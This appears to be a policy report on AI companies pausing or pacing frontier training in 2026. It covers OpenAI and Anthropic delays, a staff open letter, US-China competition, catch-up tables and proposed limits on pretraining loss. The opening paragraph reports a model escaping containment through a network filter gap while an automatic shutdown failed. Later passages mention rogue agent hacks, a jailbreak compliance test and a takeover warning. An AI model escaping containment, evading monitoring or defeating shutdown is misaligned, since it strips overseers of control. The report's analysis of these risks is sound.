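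OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which a model used a gap in a network filter to contact an outside chatbot. The expensive monitoring from August raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Days later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers within 50 days.

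### Whether rivals gained

Rivals gained little that lasted, judging by the Artificial Analysis index. After both of its pauses, OpenAI was second to Anthropic in late October, and it was second again by mid-November, after Google briefly held first place.

We can't tell from the rankings how far the pauses set OpenAI back, because nobody knows where it would have ranked without them. Its closest rival slowed down at the same time, and Google was also between large models. In August the technology writer Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the whole frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake.

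OpenAI had probably done most of GPT-6 Astra's training before August, so any loss from postponing its largest reinforcement learning run would appear in a later model. The company also chose what to stop, and a serious incident had just given it reasons to stop anyway. OpenAI evidently could interrupt part of its training for a few weeks and stay near the front while a peer did the same. But this is weak evidence of how a company would fare if it stopped everything for six months while its peers carried on.

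Pausing may even have protected OpenAI's position. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. A leader that refuses to slow down can therefore lose staff and their knowledge to rivals.

Other companies couldn't plan around these pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop and resume. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. If he was right, the companies gave up some of their lead without getting as much safety as the time allowed.

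### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November delay was closer to a free choice. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had triggered it, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and make its model weights harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index that month, but its lead was shorter than the six-week delay. With OpenAI so close, the promise in Anthropic's policy about being in the lead hardly applied.

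News reports described the decision differently. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because only a delay in releases would let Anthropic's internal lead grow.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public that month and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

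Amodei also proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This rule could slow a leader much more than a single delay would. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a new generation takes six months and work on the next one stops during the wait, 14 days would slow a developer by about 7%, and 60 to 90 days would slow it by 25 to 33%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

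The wait would recur with every generation, unlike a single pause. In the catch-up equation, a leader four months ahead that permanently slowed by 25% would keep about two-thirds of its lead over a follower with an own rate of 0.3, but a follower with an own rate of 0.9 would eventually overtake it. Amodei wants the rule in legislation, which would slow the leading American developers together but would not bind Chinese followers.

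EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date, explaining how it will make such decisions in future. At about the same time, Anthropic will also have to decide whether six weeks was long enough.

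## Positions on slowing alone, slowing together and not slowing

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 despite competitive pressure that its own leaders had described in July. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, published on 28 July. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter is good evidence of what its signers believe, but their employers also have money at stake in how governments respond.

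### The staff letter

The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparations, not a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

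akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes from the first evening found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The tally used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, so the percentages are rough, and many employees may not yet have seen the letter.

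The Decoder noted from the signers' public comments that they disagreed about what should happen next. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI didn't want the United States to slow down while competitors kept advancing. The number of signatures therefore can't show how many employees would support a slowdown by their own company.

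Signing the letter also committed no company to anything. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought it understated the danger. A much stronger statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 50,000 people signed that statement, according to the Center for AI Safety.

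Surveys can reach people who don't sign letters, but they often don't cover whether a developer should slow down alone. Fortune (2026) cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. Someone can hold that view and still think that slowing down alone would make things worse. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers included a question about what speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% of those who answered it preferred slower progress than at present, and 38% preferred faster. But the organisers told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so the answers don't show whether respondents would favour slowing down while rivals continue.

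### Bessent's case against slowing down

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects to a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He may well be right that Beijing wouldn't stop just because Washington did. If being second would be a disaster, as he believes, even a small chance of it could outweigh the benefits of extra testing.

But how fast China could go depends on more than its willingness to continue. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that in July Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers if the government found that they had stolen from American ones. The more Chinese developers' progress depends on what they take from American ones, the less they could do during an American pause.

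A country that won't stop alone might still stop under an agreement. Bessent said in May that the two governments were discussing AI, and that he didn't think they would be if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is a better argument against slowing first than against slowing together, because a smaller lead might weaken the American position in the talks. He also speaks for an administration that has largely resisted binding rules on AI.

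### Building the lead first

In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic argued that the United States should first extend its lead to 12 to 24 months. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. The longer lead would ease the pressure that a close race puts on safety testing and regulation. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI.

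The company also argued that it matters who the leader's rivals are. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures support keeping such developers from taking the lead, but they don't show that a leader with more time would use it for safety.

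A longer lead over China wouldn't relieve the competitive pressure among American companies. Anthropic could be two years ahead of DeepSeek and still only weeks ahead of OpenAI. The plan to build a lead by 2028 may also be too slow. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the danger would come before the lead is in place.

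Anthropic would benefit from much of what it requested. Chip controls and distillation bans hold back its foreign competitors, and export support would help it find customers. Its reasoning may still be sound, but this self-interest is a reason to check its claims about Chinese dependence against independent evidence.

### American developers slowing down together

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well as stay ahead. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on current models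 could greatly reduce the risk.

The second of these steps might be nearly enough if, as *America First* suggests, slower American releases would also slow China while American companies kept their internal lead. The essay's author admits that its evidence for Chinese dependence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech. The author doesn't know how confident Leech would be in that estimate.

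Slower releases wouldn't necessarily make AI development safer. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the staff letter, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems that few people can use and outsiders can't examine. The public would then get access to new AI more slowly while frontier development continued at the same pace. To avoid this, an agreement would have to cover internal models too, but American companies would then give up the growing internal lead that makes the proposal attractive.

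The companies might also design the agreement to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Companies that agree to move slowly can protect their own positions as well as the public. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said companies have also opposed rules in private that they seemed to support in public. His example, reported by Axios, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

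### Slowing down by treaty

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* raises two reasons, largely unrelated to copying, that an American agreement could fail. Developers might move abroad to escape the rules, though they would need somewhere with enough data centres. The government might also repeal the rules once the American lead began to shrink. Companies would have less reason to accept a slowdown if they expected the government to abandon it a year later.

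A treaty with China would reduce that fear. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could start with just the two countries, since others would follow them. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, told Canadian parliamentarians that computer chips offer a way to enforce a global halt, according to openparliament.ca. He said nobody could continue at anything like the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Inspectors can also find a large data centre more easily than a new training method.

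The two governments would still have to agree on how many chips each may have. A freeze at current levels would preserve America's large advantage, and *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. Washington would object if China were allowed to catch up in chips first. *America First* also cites the World Trade Organization as a warning about how slowly international bodies work.

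Amodei supports talks but wants to keep the chip controls. In his November essay, he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September. A hotline might build some trust, but it doesn't require either side to slow down.

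### Can a follower depend on copying and still overtake?

According to *America First*, the belief that Chinese developers rely on American models is in tension with the belief that China would overtake a slower America. Whether the two conflict depends on how long the slowdown lasts and who takes part. The table uses the earlier catch-up equation to show where the follower would stand relative to the leading American developers if they all halted when four months ahead. Positions are in months of normal frontier progress.

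| Share of the follower's progress that came from copying | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 behind | 1.2 ahead | 6.0 ahead | 15.6 ahead |
| 50% | 1.5 behind | 0.2 ahead | 3.2 ahead | 9.2 ahead |
| 80% | 1.7 behind | 0.5 behind | 0.8 ahead | 3.2 ahead |
| 95% | 1.9 behind | 0.8 behind | Level | 0.6 ahead |

Someone can therefore consistently believe that copying provides 80% of a follower's progress and that the follower would overtake a halted leader, but only if the halt lasts more than eight months. After a year, the follower would be less than a month ahead. If the follower's own rate were between 0.3 and 0.9, the range used earlier, it would be 1.5 to 7 months ahead after a year. Anyone who thinks China depends heavily on copying needs another assumption to predict that it would have a large lead after a short halt.

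Theft alone would change the result. A follower that stole the leaders' best model on the day of the halt would catch up immediately, and even if it had relied on copying for 80% of its progress, it would be 2.4 months ahead after a year. The follower would also progress faster if it got more chips or moved staff from copying to original research.

A company can be right to fear that copiers would overtake it if it stopped alone, even if they would stall whenever the whole frontier stopped. The two beliefs are easiest to reconcile if only one American company stops, because followers can keep copying the others. A follower four months behind would then reach the halted company's level in four months, even if it couldn't make any progress by itself.

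Geoffrey Irving's case for stopping alone doesn't depend on keeping the lead, since he argues that each stop lowers the danger and makes the next one easier. For anyone who wants to keep the lead, the risk of losing it by slowing alone is a strong reason to prefer a joint slowdown. That risk also explains why Anthropic can complain about copying and still worry about losing its place.

### Permission and proof

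Those calling for a joint slowdown mostly seem to want somebody else to organise it. The staff letter was addressed to the US government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, because AI was probably moving faster than governments could act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the staff letter but also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for a joint slowdown before the government got involved.

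Antitrust law is one reason AI companies can't just agree among themselves to slow down. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, or it could set the same limit for every company so that they wouldn't need an agreement.

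Companies would also need to know that their rivals were keeping to the limit. Amodei proposes evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and says a recent White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. But evaluators can't always publish their evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. This problem is worse when rivals can copy cheaply, because the details that would best prove a company has slowed may also help them catch up. Evaluators could see those details and publish only whether the company had complied, provided rivals trusted the evaluators.

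Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The last of these could be the basis for a limit on work that improves AI capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that such a limit must slow progress substantially, that experts must be able to agree on how to classify most work, and that companies must not be able to escape the limit by renaming their work.

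A company might describe reinforcement learning on programming tasks as product development, although the training also makes its next model better at AI research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting all work as capabilities work would be simplest, but then companies couldn't use their remaining computing power for safety research.

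### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI has proposed limiting the ability of models instead of the computing power used to improve them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that a developer would have to prove its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

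OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this eight days earlier. A model's pretraining loss shows how well it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, so the two numbers carry the same information. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Those values mean that the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37% and 47%.

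Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

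Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss figure by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. His figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback.

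| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was less capable than o1 or o3, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3. Pachocki proposes using "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two men disagree less than they appear to in the table. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research.

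Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 1.2 on a word, but one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6, even though they predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared secret text would remove both problems, as long as the text stayed out of the training data.

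Each company's proposal suits it in some ways. When OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI ranked second. A common limit holds back whichever company reaches it first and lets the others catch up. Anthropic has reason to resist a measure that could make its models reach the limit early. But OpenAI also gave something up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the numbers, while Kaplan's includes evaluators working inside the companies.

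A limit on pretraining loss would also do little to restrain followers that copy, even if they accepted it. Distillation and reinforcement learning usually come after pretraining, so a follower could stop at the agreed loss and still improve its model by training it on a leader's outputs. A shared limit would therefore have to cover finished models as well.
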